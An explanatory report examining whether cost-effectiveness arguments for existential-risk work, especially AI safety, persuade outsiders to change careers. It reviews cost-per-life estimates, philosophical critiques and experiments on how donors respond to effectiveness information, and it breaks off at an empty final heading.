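# Do arguments about existential risk persuade outsiders to change careers? The evidence on persuasion and recruitment

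## What is the dispute about, and who counts as an outsider?

An existential risk (often shortened to x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur in a future that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of disaster on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but very probably not an existential one. Philosophers have not settled the exact boundary. Greaves (2023) surveyed the candidate definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and one open question is whether to define the catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential or as a loss of expected value.

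Much of the work on these risks draws on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members disagree about what those ways are. Some give to malaria charities, some try to improve the lives of farmed animals, and a large group prioritises existential risk. Members of that group often accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in the movement, illustrates the view by comparing a nuclear war that kills everybody with one that kills 99 per cent and leaves survivors who rebuild. The first is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if the generations who would have lived afterwards count too.

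Effective altruists also rank causes against one another, which most people who give to charity never do. They compare the good done per dollar or per working year. 80,000 Hours scores each problem on its scale, how few resources it already attracts, and how far extra effort would go towards solving it, then multiplies the scores. It estimates that the right choice of problem could raise a person's impact more than a hundredfold, though some of the arithmetic behind that figure is contestable. Its founders began with global poverty in 2009, moved on to factory farming and then to future generations, and by 2016 had settled on AI as the technology most likely to transform the world. The organisation now ranks loss of control of advanced AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics nearly equal at the top, with global health and climate change further down.

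The comparison has moved some people. One of the founders of 80,000 Hours traces the organisation back to a chart that ranked health treatments by how much illness each prevented per dollar. The dispute is about whether the comparison also moves people who are less drawn to charts.

### Why the field wants recruits

Few people work on these problems. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people do research on AI alignment and control (roughly, getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people intend, and keeping them in check if they don't), and that only tens work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power. Investors put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into making AI more capable. The field is small enough that one able newcomer is a noticeable addition, and 80,000 Hours tells its readers that they could still be among the first 10,000 people in it.

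Beliefs about AI timelines, meaning how long until AI reaches some specified, very high capability, add some urgency. A recruit who needs five years of training could contribute little if AI reaches that level in four.

Recruiting others can also multiply a person's impact. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The author accepts this up to a point, but objects that if everybody recruited, nobody would be left to do the research. The multiplier also depends on recruits doing the work, so people who are impressed by a talk but go back to their old jobs add nothing to it.

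*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological paper, treats career advice and web forums as part of how the AI safety community sustains itself. It opens with an imagined student whose path, it contends, approximates a real one. The student is studying computer science at an American university and has begun to wonder about the ethics of the technology. To find like-minded people, the student joins a society, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), finds the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The story is plausible, but this student went looking for the argument before anyone presented it.

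### The question

In this report, an outsider is someone who neither works on existential risk nor belongs to a community that prioritizes it. The dispute is about whether telling outsiders that work on existential risk does more good than other work changes what they do.

That question is narrower than whether people can come to fear AI or pandemics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) profiles John Sherman, who spent decades in television and video production and says he knew nothing about AI until a few years ago. Then he read a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, who wrote that he expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. Sherman now runs a non-profit that explains the danger to the public. He was an outsider who changed careers after reading an argument, but the argument was that he and his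 family might die. In that account, nobody showed him that an hour spent on AI risk saves more lives than an hour spent on malaria, so his case is no evidence that this comparison would have persuaded him.

Sherman himself doubts that the main obstacle is persuading people that superintelligence is bad. He told Transformer that the task is instead "about persuading people that they can make a difference". If he is right, a stronger argument that the cause ranks first will not recruit many people, because what holds them back is doubt that they can help.

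### Five outcomes that people confuse

An argument about existential risk can succeed to different degrees. A listener may come to believe that the risk is real, rank it above other problems, or form an intention to act on it. Some listeners change jobs, and some of those are still in the field years later. People who disagree about whether the argument works are often looking at different outcomes.

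People easily confuse believing that a risk is serious with ranking it above other problems. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, along with the chief executives of three leading AI companies, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not rank AI above those risks, and signing it committed nobody to changing their work. The same distinction came up when Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* that advocates reduce their case to the danger itself. One commenter replied that saying only that the risks from AI and biology are really important leaves out much of what had convinced them that this was the best thing to work on. The commenter has a point, because a malaria researcher can accept that AI might kill everybody and still think she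 is needed more in malaria research.

People who rank a cause first do not necessarily work on it. One reader of *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered animal welfare the most important issue of our time and gave money only to animal charities, but did not work on the problem or plan to, expecting to be no good at it. The reader was instead considering a job in AI safety, where their skills might be of some use. Similarly, an engineer could rank AI risk first but stay in bridge design because they expect to be no good at working on AI risk.

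Someone who decides to change careers still has to find a job. The same post uses the invented example of Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to effective charities and has saved enough to spend six months looking for work in AI safety. Alice is already persuaded, but she needs an offer. Her chance of getting one depends on how many jobs there are, how many other people apply and how good they are, none of which she can easily find out. On the post's illustrative figures, she will more likely than not fail, but the attempt still roughly breaks even for her because she values the new role so highly. If she failed, a later count of career changes would not distinguish her from someone who had dismissed the argument.

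People who stay in existential-risk careers may do so out of lasting conviction, but they also have a reason to keep believing in the risk, because their jobs depend on it. *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk* makes this point, in an essay by a dissenter who knows the argument well and rejects the career. The essay supports working on an asteroid due in ten years, because people would deal with it and move on. It objects to talented people being frightened by a thought experiment as students, building careers on it and getting stuck, when they might have been curing diseases. The essay offers no evidence for this speculation about motive, but it is a fair warning that years of service don't prove that the original argument was sound, or that the person still finds it so.

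The outcomes also do not always come in order. Nanda was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree, and he was sceptical of longtermism. According to 80,000 Hours, its advisers introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, and he concluded only around then that advanced AI posed a real risk to people alive today and that he could do something about it. He joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and now leads a team there that studies the inner workings of AI models. He had tried the work before he was fully convinced, and his reasons for doing it did not depend on longtermism. His case counts as "changing jobs" only if the phrase covers students who take a different first job from the one they expected.

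### Three audiences

Outsiders are not all alike, and a result from one group may say little about another.

Most members of the general public have never encountered the argument, and few could take up research on AI alignment or pandemic prevention next year if they wanted to. Advocates who address them usually want something other than career changes. Transformer argues that the AI safety field is "mostly talking to itself" and that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over AI companies than researchers do. Critics of this view include the commentator Anton Leicht, who fears that a popular movement would end up dropping existential risk in favour of issues that attract more support. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* argues that advocates have already convinced nearly everyone they ever will in the online circles where they usually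 make their case, and that the general public is the audience left. These writers are concerned with votes and political pressure, and success there would show that the public can come to believe in the danger, but not whether the argument leads people to change careers. Advocates also disagree about framing, the words and emphasis they use to present the same cause, and wording that suits voters may not suit a biologist.

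A second audience consists of people already inclined to effective altruism. They may never have heard of the movement, but they like to compare options using numbers and feel some desire to help strangers in need. 80,000 Hours describes one such person, Richard, who worked in international development and made sure that aid money went to the most cost-effective programmes. He had no pet and no special fondness for animals. When he learned how many animals live in factory farms and how little money goes to helping them, he became convinced that he should switch. After visiting a farm and a slaughterhouse, he joined an organisation that promotes alternatives to meat. This is a clear example of such a comparison changing a career, although Richard already made similar comparisons for a living, and the visit may also have influenced him.

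Specialists with relevant skills, such as machine-learning researchers, biologists, security engineers and civil servants, are another group. They can do the work soonest, and the change asked of them may be modest, since 80,000 Hours advises skilled people to apply their existing skills to a pressing problem where they can. They also have their own professional opinions. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared concern about an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Comparing lives saved per hour won't persuade a specialist who thinks the probability of catastrophe is close to zero, and may not be needed to persuade one who thinks it is high.

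### Three ways to misread the evidence

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people studied were already inclined towards the result. A survey of people leaving a jazz concert, for example, would overstate how much the town likes jazz. Surveys of effective altruism forum readers, or of students who signed up for a course on AI risk, have the same problem. So does relying on the stories of Richard and Nanda, which appear on the website of a career advice organisation that has good reason to publish its successes.

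The counterfactual is what would have happened without the argument, programme or person in question. If a hospital hires a nurse from several strong applicants, the runner-up would have got the job had she not applied, so her contribution is only the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* applies this reasoning to competitive jobs in AI safety. The same reasoning applies to persuasion. If a student hears a talk and then moves into the field, the talk made a difference only to the extent that the student would otherwise have chosen another field or entered this one later.

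The intention-action gap is the difference between what people say they would do and what they then do. For example, someone may sincerely decide in January to give up meat and be eating it again by March. 80,000 Hours describes a wider gap, between knowing an argument and acting on it. It observes that most people already know the arguments for vegetarianism but have not changed what they eat, and concludes that animal advocates do better to press companies for reforms than to persuade individuals one at a time. This raises a doubt about the organisation's own work in career advice, since changing jobs is much harder than changing what one eats.

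## What does the cost-effectiveness argument say, and does it hold?

The simplest version of the argument counts only people alive today. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, then making it less likely saves lives "in expectation", which means on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. On this way of counting, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,000 people is worth one life. So:

cost per life = money spent ÷ (population × absolute fall in risk)

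The word "absolute" matters because a fall in risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent is an absolute fall of 0.1 percentage points but a relative fall of 1 per cent.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through an example of what it would cost to save a life by reducing the risk from AI. It takes an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1 per cent, and assumes the spending lasts 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. It takes the size of the risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10 per cent. A 1 per cent cut lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points, and 0.1 per cent of 8 billion people is 8 million, so the cost is $375 a life.

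The post compares this with $4,500, its figure for saving a life through the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, and finds AI work twelve times cheaper. The benchmark has changed little since. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. These are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell (2021) describes its estimates as often highly uncertain and expects future grants to achieve somewhat less per dollar.

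### What the $375 rests on

The result depends almost entirely on how much of the risk the money removes, and the 1 per cent figure is a guess. The post notes that 80,000 Hours may have meant either a relative or an absolute cut, and it uses a relative cut as the more reasonable reading. An absolute cut would make the cost $37.50. If the relative cut is 0.01 per cent, the cost is $37,500 and malaria nets are much more cost-effective.

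| AI risk this century | Share of it removed by $3 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8,000,000 | $375 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 800,000 | $3,750 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 80,000 | $37,500 |
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | $3,750 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 8,000 | $375,000 |

The $3 billion has to reduce a 10 per cent risk by about one part in 1,200 to match a charity that saves a life for $4,500. Nobody has measured whether it would reduce the risk by one part in 100 or one part in 10,000.

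The post's figure for engineered pandemics is even weaker. It starts from a published estimate that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1 per cent. With Ord's estimate of 3 per cent for the risk itself, that comes to about $104,000 per life saved. The post then lowers this to $1,000, partly because the paper called its own estimate conservative and partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. Those are fair reasons to adjust the figure, but they don't justify dividing it by a hundred.

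Counting lives also leaves out how long each would have lasted. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) counts years instead. With a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow, or 247 billion years for the 7.6 billion people then alive. Malaria charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them. If the catastrophe came late in the century, many people alive today would already have died of something else. Both points weaken the case for AI work. But if extinction is five years away, a child saved from malaria gains five years instead of about 40, so health work is worth an eighth as much, according to a comment on another forum post, *What does good look like for longtermism*.

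### From dollars to a career

The expected number of lives a career saves is the population multiplied by the absolute fall in risk that the career brings about. Suppose the $100 million a year employs 500 people at $200,000 each, and each stays for 30 years. If the whole programme saves 8 million lives, each career saves 16,000. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly one life for every four hours of work. If the programme removes only 0.01 per cent of the risk, each career saves 160 lives, or one for every 375 hours.

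Someone who stays in an ordinary job and gives $20,000 a year for 30 years saves about 133 people, at $4,500 a life. The AI researcher seems slightly ahead even on the pessimistic figure of 160. But somebody has to pay the researcher $6 million over those 30 years, which would save about 1,300 lives if given to health charities. Whether those lives count against the career depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. And if the runner-up for the job would have done 90 per cent as much, the researcher's 16,000 lives fall to 1,600, and the pessimistic 160 to 16.

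To equal the donor's 133 lives, the researcher must lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 60 million. That sounds easy, but nobody can tell from the inside whether their work has done it. (A career that delays dangerous AI, instead of making it safer, needs a different calculation.)

### Is a 1 per cent risk enough?

In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* (2022), Nanda argued that newcomers can skip most of the philosophy. He claimed that either of two beliefs is enough to justify most of what effective altruists do about existential risk: that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that biological threats have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own reasons for working on AI safety do not depend on longtermism, and he would leave future generations out of an introduction because each extra premise is another place to lose the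 listener. Nor do people need to know about expected value to care about small risks, since those who have never heard of it still want bridges and planes to be much safer than 99.9 per cent.

Nanda's thresholds give the size of the danger but not how much one person can do about it. At a 1 per cent AI risk, with the same optimistic 1 per cent cut, saving a life costs $3,750, about the same as through GiveWell's charities. At a 0.1 per cent biological risk, even the post's optimistic price for pandemic work comes to $30,000 a life. Nanda's own estimate of AI risk was 10 to 20 per cent, which makes the cost per life much lower. Someone who accepts only his minimum has a good reason to think society should take the danger seriously, but not yet a reason to leave malaria research.

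*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* makes this reply using estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and animal welfare, which all fall between $375 and $1,250 per life or equivalent. The post treats differences of ten or even a hundred times as within the margin of error, so these estimates can't show which cause comes first. One commenter adds that returns diminish. The first billion dollars may be very well spent, but tens of billions will probably follow over the next few decades, and a donation made at that point might achieve 10 to 100 times less. The commenter thinks ranking existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one.

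If only people alive today matter, there is little reason to prioritise preventing extinction over preventing catastrophes that kill nearly as many people. Nanda accepts something close to this. He says that the collapse of civilisation is bad enough for him and that the distinction between collapse and extinction matters more to longtermists.

His best defence is that most people don't choose by calculation. Another commenter on the post observed that if you ask a normal person whether to save everyone they love or give chickens bigger cages, the answer won't depend on the numbers. That may be true, but it doesn't defend the cost-effectiveness argument, and whether people act on such numbers is a separate question. An advocate who tells a malaria researcher that AI work saves more lives per hour is making a quantitative claim and should show her the estimates behind it.

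### The test a government would use

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply American practice to the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They want an argument that voters could accept. They think longtermism goes too far because it would have governments impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk.

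Shulman and Thornley borrow Ord's estimates for the next century: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, they combine to about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population below 9 billion. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

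They then list things a government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.

Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on those lives using the "value of a statistical life", which scales up what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. At that value, the lowest the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 per cent a year for a decade. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley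 consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

This is a strong case for public spending, even if the risk estimates are far off, but it gives much weaker support to the claim about careers. Worldwide, a cut of 0.1 points in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives, so $400 billion comes to $80,000 a life, or $16,000 with the larger cut. Either price is good value for a government that will pay $7 million to save a life, but not for a donor who can save a child for $4,500, at least if only the present generation counts. According to an 80,000 Hours newsletter quoted in a comment on the forum post, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass a government's test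 at any cost below $16.5 trillion, but would beat GiveWell's charities only below $234 billion. The best items on Shulman and Thornley's list will do better than the average, and AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. But they don't estimate how much of the fall in risk would come from that $10 billion, which a prospective AI researcher needs to know.

### Adding future people

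Many advocates would say that this leaves out most of what is at stake. Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, and no health charity could match that.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this reasoning goes wrong even if future people count fully. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, since we probably won't last long. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand.

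If we remove some fraction of this century's risk and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged, the benefit is that fraction of v, the value of one century of human life. This holds whatever the initial risk was. A higher risk gives us more to remove, but it also means that the people we save will probably face another catastrophe soon, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far from astronomical, and a higher estimate of the risk does not increase that value.

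Thorstad then looks for ways to restore the larger value. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is still worth only half a century like the present one. A 10 per cent cut in every future century's risk is worth five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the chance of surviving for a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk would have to fall to about 1.6 in a million per century, from the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists accept. Thorstad also recalculates the cost per year of life of the $250 billion pandemic programme, which the original paper put at between 13 cents and $5 on its most favourable model. After allowing for other risks of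 20 per cent per century, and for the likelihood that spending today affects only this century, he gets $250 to $1,000, compared with his benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities. He adds that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, as some demographers project, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

This weakens the $375 calculation less than one might expect, because that calculation never counted future people. Thorstad's simple model even improves the result. With a total risk of 20 per cent and a steady population of 8 billion, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points gains about 4 billion years of life, so the $3 billion buys them at 75 cents each. If the money achieves only a hundredth as much, each year costs $75, close to the health benchmark. Someone can therefore accept Thorstad's model and still think that AI work is the better buy, if they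 believe the original guess about what the money achieves.

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may not stay high. On what he calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, we are in unusual danger now, but if we survive it, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but argues that the evidence for it is poor. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that even a small chance that the hypothesis is true is enough to restore that value. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that the risk will always be 20 per cent per century, but give a 1 per cent chance to its falling to one in a million after this century. Getting through this century safely is then worth about 10,000 centuries of human life, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. By the same reasoning,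 a 1 per cent chance that humanity fills the galaxy adds more to the expected value than a 99 per cent chance that its population dwindles.

I think this reply works as arithmetic, but the listener has to accept a conclusion that depends on the least likely scenarios, and Bentham's Bulldog goes on to invoke the possibility of infinite value. A commenter there points out that the case now also depends on believing that a technology dangerous enough to kill us could, if we handle it well, remove nearly all other risks. Many people reject that, including anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. The argument began as a long division involving 8 billion people, and these additions make it much harder for a stranger to accept.

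### Can anyone know these numbers?

A sceptic may accept every formula above and object that the inputs are made up. Estimates of this kind have shrunk under scrutiny before, even in global health, where researchers can run trials. One published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43. Work on existential risk has no trial that could expose a similar mistake. In *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger, who works for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, says one attraction of global health is feedback, because funders can learn as they go and can plausibly look back and see that their work made a difference.

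Guesses about the cost of reducing existential risk vary widely. The comment on *What does good look like for longtermism* suggests that work to slow AI down could cost as little as $1 million for each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed. Shulman and Thornley's programme, on their more realistic estimate, would cost $8 billion for the same reduction in catastrophic risk. Their programme includes different work, and they are deliberately cautious about costs, but a gap of 8,000 times is far larger than the twelvefold advantage that the argument was meant to prove. Anyone who picks the cause with the best guess from a wide range is also likely to pick one whose cost-effectiveness somebody has overestimated.

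The best answer is that uncertainty is not a reason to treat the benefit as zero, since the true figure could be better or worse than the guess. Some of the work can also be justified with firmer evidence. Shulman and Thornley note that one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and that pandemics that bad have come about once a century. If a programme cut the yearly chance of another from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, it would be worth up to $32 billion a year, even without forecasting anything unprecedented. Their pandemic measures cost less than that. There is no similar historical record to support the case for AI alignment research, so the objection is strongest against the cause that 80,000 Hours most wants people to join.

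### Could the careers themselves do harm?

The formula also assumes that the work lowers the risk. Guzey doubts this in *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*. He believes that people bring about more of whatever they pay attention to, though he admits that this is almost metaphysical. His example is Sam Altman's statement that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, by interesting people in it, inspiring Altman to start OpenAI and helping DeepMind raise money early on. If Altman is right, the best-known career in the field may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

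Guzey complains that people in the field depend on the danger for their jobs. He adds a remark by the writer Patrick McKenzie that if you want a problem solved, you should give it to someone as a project, and if you don't, you should give it to someone as a job. A department whose budget depends on a problem will report every year that the problem has become more pressing.

Guzey's regret that these people are not curing diseases is not really an objection to the cost-effectiveness argument, because the argument compares one use of a career with another. If a talented student would do more good in medicine, the calculation should show that. His point about incentives is a good reason to discount what people in the field say about the size of the risk, but it applies equally to oncologists, and few people conclude that nobody should become an oncologist. Since Guzey makes an exception for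 an approaching asteroid, he needs to show that AI is different, and his essay never examines the case that AI is dangerous.

The Yudkowsky example is harder to dismiss. It is one person's opinion about one career, but it shows how a recruit could increase the risk, in which case a more talented recruit would do more damage. Recruits can reduce that danger by choosing their work carefully, since someone who improves the detection of new pathogens is less likely to start an arms race than someone who tells investors how powerful AI will be.

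## Do people choose by cost-effectiveness when they are shown it?

The claim that existential-risk work saves more lives per dollar can only persuade people who tend to choose an option when they see that it does more good. Most of the research on whether people choose this way is about charitable donations. Psychologists recruit a few hundred people, usually from online panels that pay small fees for answering questions, offer them a choice of charities, and vary what they are told about each.

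### How far apart do donors think charities are?

In *Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* (2020), the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues asked 168 Americans how much money an average charity would need to save as many lives as the most cost-effective charity for the world's poorest people could save with $1,000. The median answer implied that the best charity was 1.5 times as effective as an average one. The median was 2 among 200 people on the Oxford University campus, 50 among 861 effective altruists, and 100 among 45 experts on global poverty. The experts' figure is only their opinion, and a quarter of them put the ratio at 14 or lower. Still, three-quarters of the lay participants put it no higher than 4.

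Happier Lives Institute's *The best charities to donate to* (2025) reports a similar gap. The institute estimates that the best charities do about 1,000 times as much good as a typical charity in a rich country, and says people underestimate that advantage by a factor of more than 300. That would imply people guess the best charities do about three times as much good.

The Americans in the 2020 study also thought the best charity could save a life for $100. GiveWell puts the cost at $3,500 to $5,500. Most people given accurate information would therefore learn that good charities differ more in cost-effectiveness than they supposed, but also that saving a life costs far more.

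More people give only to the best charity when they are told it is far more effective, but many still split their donation. Caviola's team asked 423 Americans to allocate an imaginary $100, either all to a top charity or $60 to the top charity and $40 to an average one. Among those given no ratio, 37 per cent gave everything to the top charity. The share was 38 per cent among those who read that it was 1.5 times as effective, and 56 per cent among those who read that it was 100 times as effective, with the other 44 per cent still giving $40 to the average charity.

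The paper's supplement reports weaker results. When 515 people could divide $100 as they liked, they gave the top charity an average of $65 at a ratio of 1.5, $71 at a ratio of 10 and $70 at a ratio of 100. These differences were too small to rule out chance. A ratio of 10 is close to the twelvefold advantage that the $375 calculation gave to AI work. People believed the ratios they were shown, since their own estimates afterwards matched them, but the ratios barely affected their giving. In another experiment, 518 people decided how much of a possible $100 voucher to give to a single charity, and the ratio made no difference.

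One of these experiments tested how people choose between causes. Researchers told 302 people that an arthritis research charity was either 1.5 or 100 times as effective as a cancer research charity, and asked them to split $100 between the two. People gave the arthritis charity $53 at the lower ratio and $49 at the higher one. When the researchers added a graph of how much health each split would buy, the arthritis charity got $56 at the lower ratio and $68 at the higher one. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers say they are not confident in it.

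The largest effect came from a different kind of task, in which the researchers named five charities, said that one was far better than the rest, and offered to reveal which one for $50 of the $100. The share of people who paid rose from 15 per cent at a ratio of 1.5 to 60 per cent at a ratio of 100, and most of those who paid at the higher ratio then gave to the best charity. The researchers suspect that the trade-off was unusually easy to see, but the result suggests that a large ratio can lead people to look into their options.

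In separate experiments reported in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020) found that donors lacked both knowledge and motivation, and concluded that people give consistently to effective charities only when they have both.

### Choosing the lower-rated charity on purpose

*Impediments to effective altruism* (Berman, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) found that people can recognise that one charity does more good and still accept a donor choosing another. Its 404 participants read about Mary, who could give either to a charity that feeds children in Africa or to one that trains homeless people in her own community. For $100, the first would feed five children for a month, and the second would give one person two hours of training. When Mary felt a bond with her local community, participants leaned towards saying that she should give locally, with an average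 of 3.0 on a scale where 7 meant definitely Africa. When asked which charity would do the most good for the most people, they leaned towards Africa, at 4.6. This is a fairly large gap, about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary).

Another of the experiments asked 401 people to put an imaginary $250 into one of 18 charities or one of 18 stocks. Each had a score for effectiveness or financial return from a website described as extremely accurate. Half of the investors picked the top-rated stock, but only 32 per cent of the donors picked the top-rated charity. The weight donors gave to their own values and feelings explained the difference. They did not doubt the scores, and were slightly more willing than the investors to say that such ratings are possible. In a survey of 126 people by Berman and colleagues, participants considered choosing a charity about as much a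 matter of taste as choosing a restaurant, and much more so than choosing an investment or a medical treatment.

Donors do give effectiveness some weight, since they picked the best charity more often than the one in 18 expected by chance. In a follow-up with 403 people, both donors and investors were more likely to pick the top option when scores ranged from 0 to 100 than when they ranged from 75 to 100. But the numbers had less influence when the options belonged to different causes than when they belonged to the same one. This suggests that such numbers will be less persuasive in an argument that asks people to leave one cause for another.

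### Real donors and real letters

Most of those choices were hypothetical, but the economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested real ones in the regular mailings of Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that combines small loans with training in business and health. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* summarises the results. In 2007 and 2008 the charity wrote to 21,643 people who had given recently. Some received a story about a woman it had helped, and others received the same story with a different last paragraph, which said that researchers had measured the programme's effects scientifically.

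Overall, the evidence changed neither the number of people who gave nor the amount, but it had opposite effects on larger and smaller donors. People who had previously given $100 or more became more likely to give, and gave an average of $12.98 more than the comparison group's $92.17. Smaller donors became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from a base of 27.5 per cent. J-PAL reports the researchers' guess that analysis distracted small donors from the emotion that usually prompts them to give.

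The wording of the letters suggests a simpler possibility, that small donors reacted more to the loss of a personal story than to the science that replaced it. *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, a post on LessWrong, reproduces both versions of the paragraph from one of the mailings. The scientific version replaced a description of a borrower called Rita, her five hungry children and her small plot of mango trees. Neither version gave a cost per person helped or mentioned any other charity, so the experiment tested how donors respond to evidence that a programme works, not to evidence that it works better than the alternatives.

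Berge, Berge and colleagues (2026) tested how information about effective altruism affected real donations in an online experiment. The information increased support for charities that work abroad, particularly among people who had little trust in charities and who distinguished more sharply between people near and far. It had no effect on donations to advocacy organisations, which matters here because a good deal of existential-risk work is advocacy.

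### Do philosophical arguments raise giving?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent several years testing whether moral arguments make people more generous. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments in which participants read an argument for giving, a story about a child whom charity had helped, both, or a neutral text such as a page from a school physics book. Some then said how much of $10 they would donate, while others had a 10 per cent chance of winning $10 and could pledge part of it. Schwitzgebel wrote in *This Philosophical Argument Convinced People to Give More to Charity* (Nautilus) that the stories had raised donations but the arguments never had.

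He wondered whether the arguments were at fault, and held a contest for better ones. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports the results. The researchers collected 90 arguments, picked five that looked promising, and tested them on 2,161 people. Out of a possible $10, those who read one of the five gave about $1 more than those who read a neutral text.

The winner came from the philosophers Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer, and the blog post *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020) reprints part of it. They argue that a donation of as little as $25 can prevent someone in a poor country from going blind, while most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They conclude that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's. According to the post, this was the shortest of the winning arguments and the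 least purely philosophical.

The argument does use a cost per outcome, which gives some support to the idea that numbers can persuade. But it compares the $25 with what readers would pay for their own child, not with what another charity could do with the money. Such an argument can make people give more without helping them choose where to give. Advocates for reducing existential risk would also struggle to copy it, because they have no cost figure as firm as $25.

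In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) tested Singer's argument that if we would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, we should also help children far away. They added that evolution may explain why we favour people nearby, and that this origin gives us no reason to trust the preference. The argument raised donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of a photograph of a child in need. So reasoning can persuade some people, at least to give small sums to a cause that nearly everyone already thinks is good.

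### Is extinction in a class of its own?

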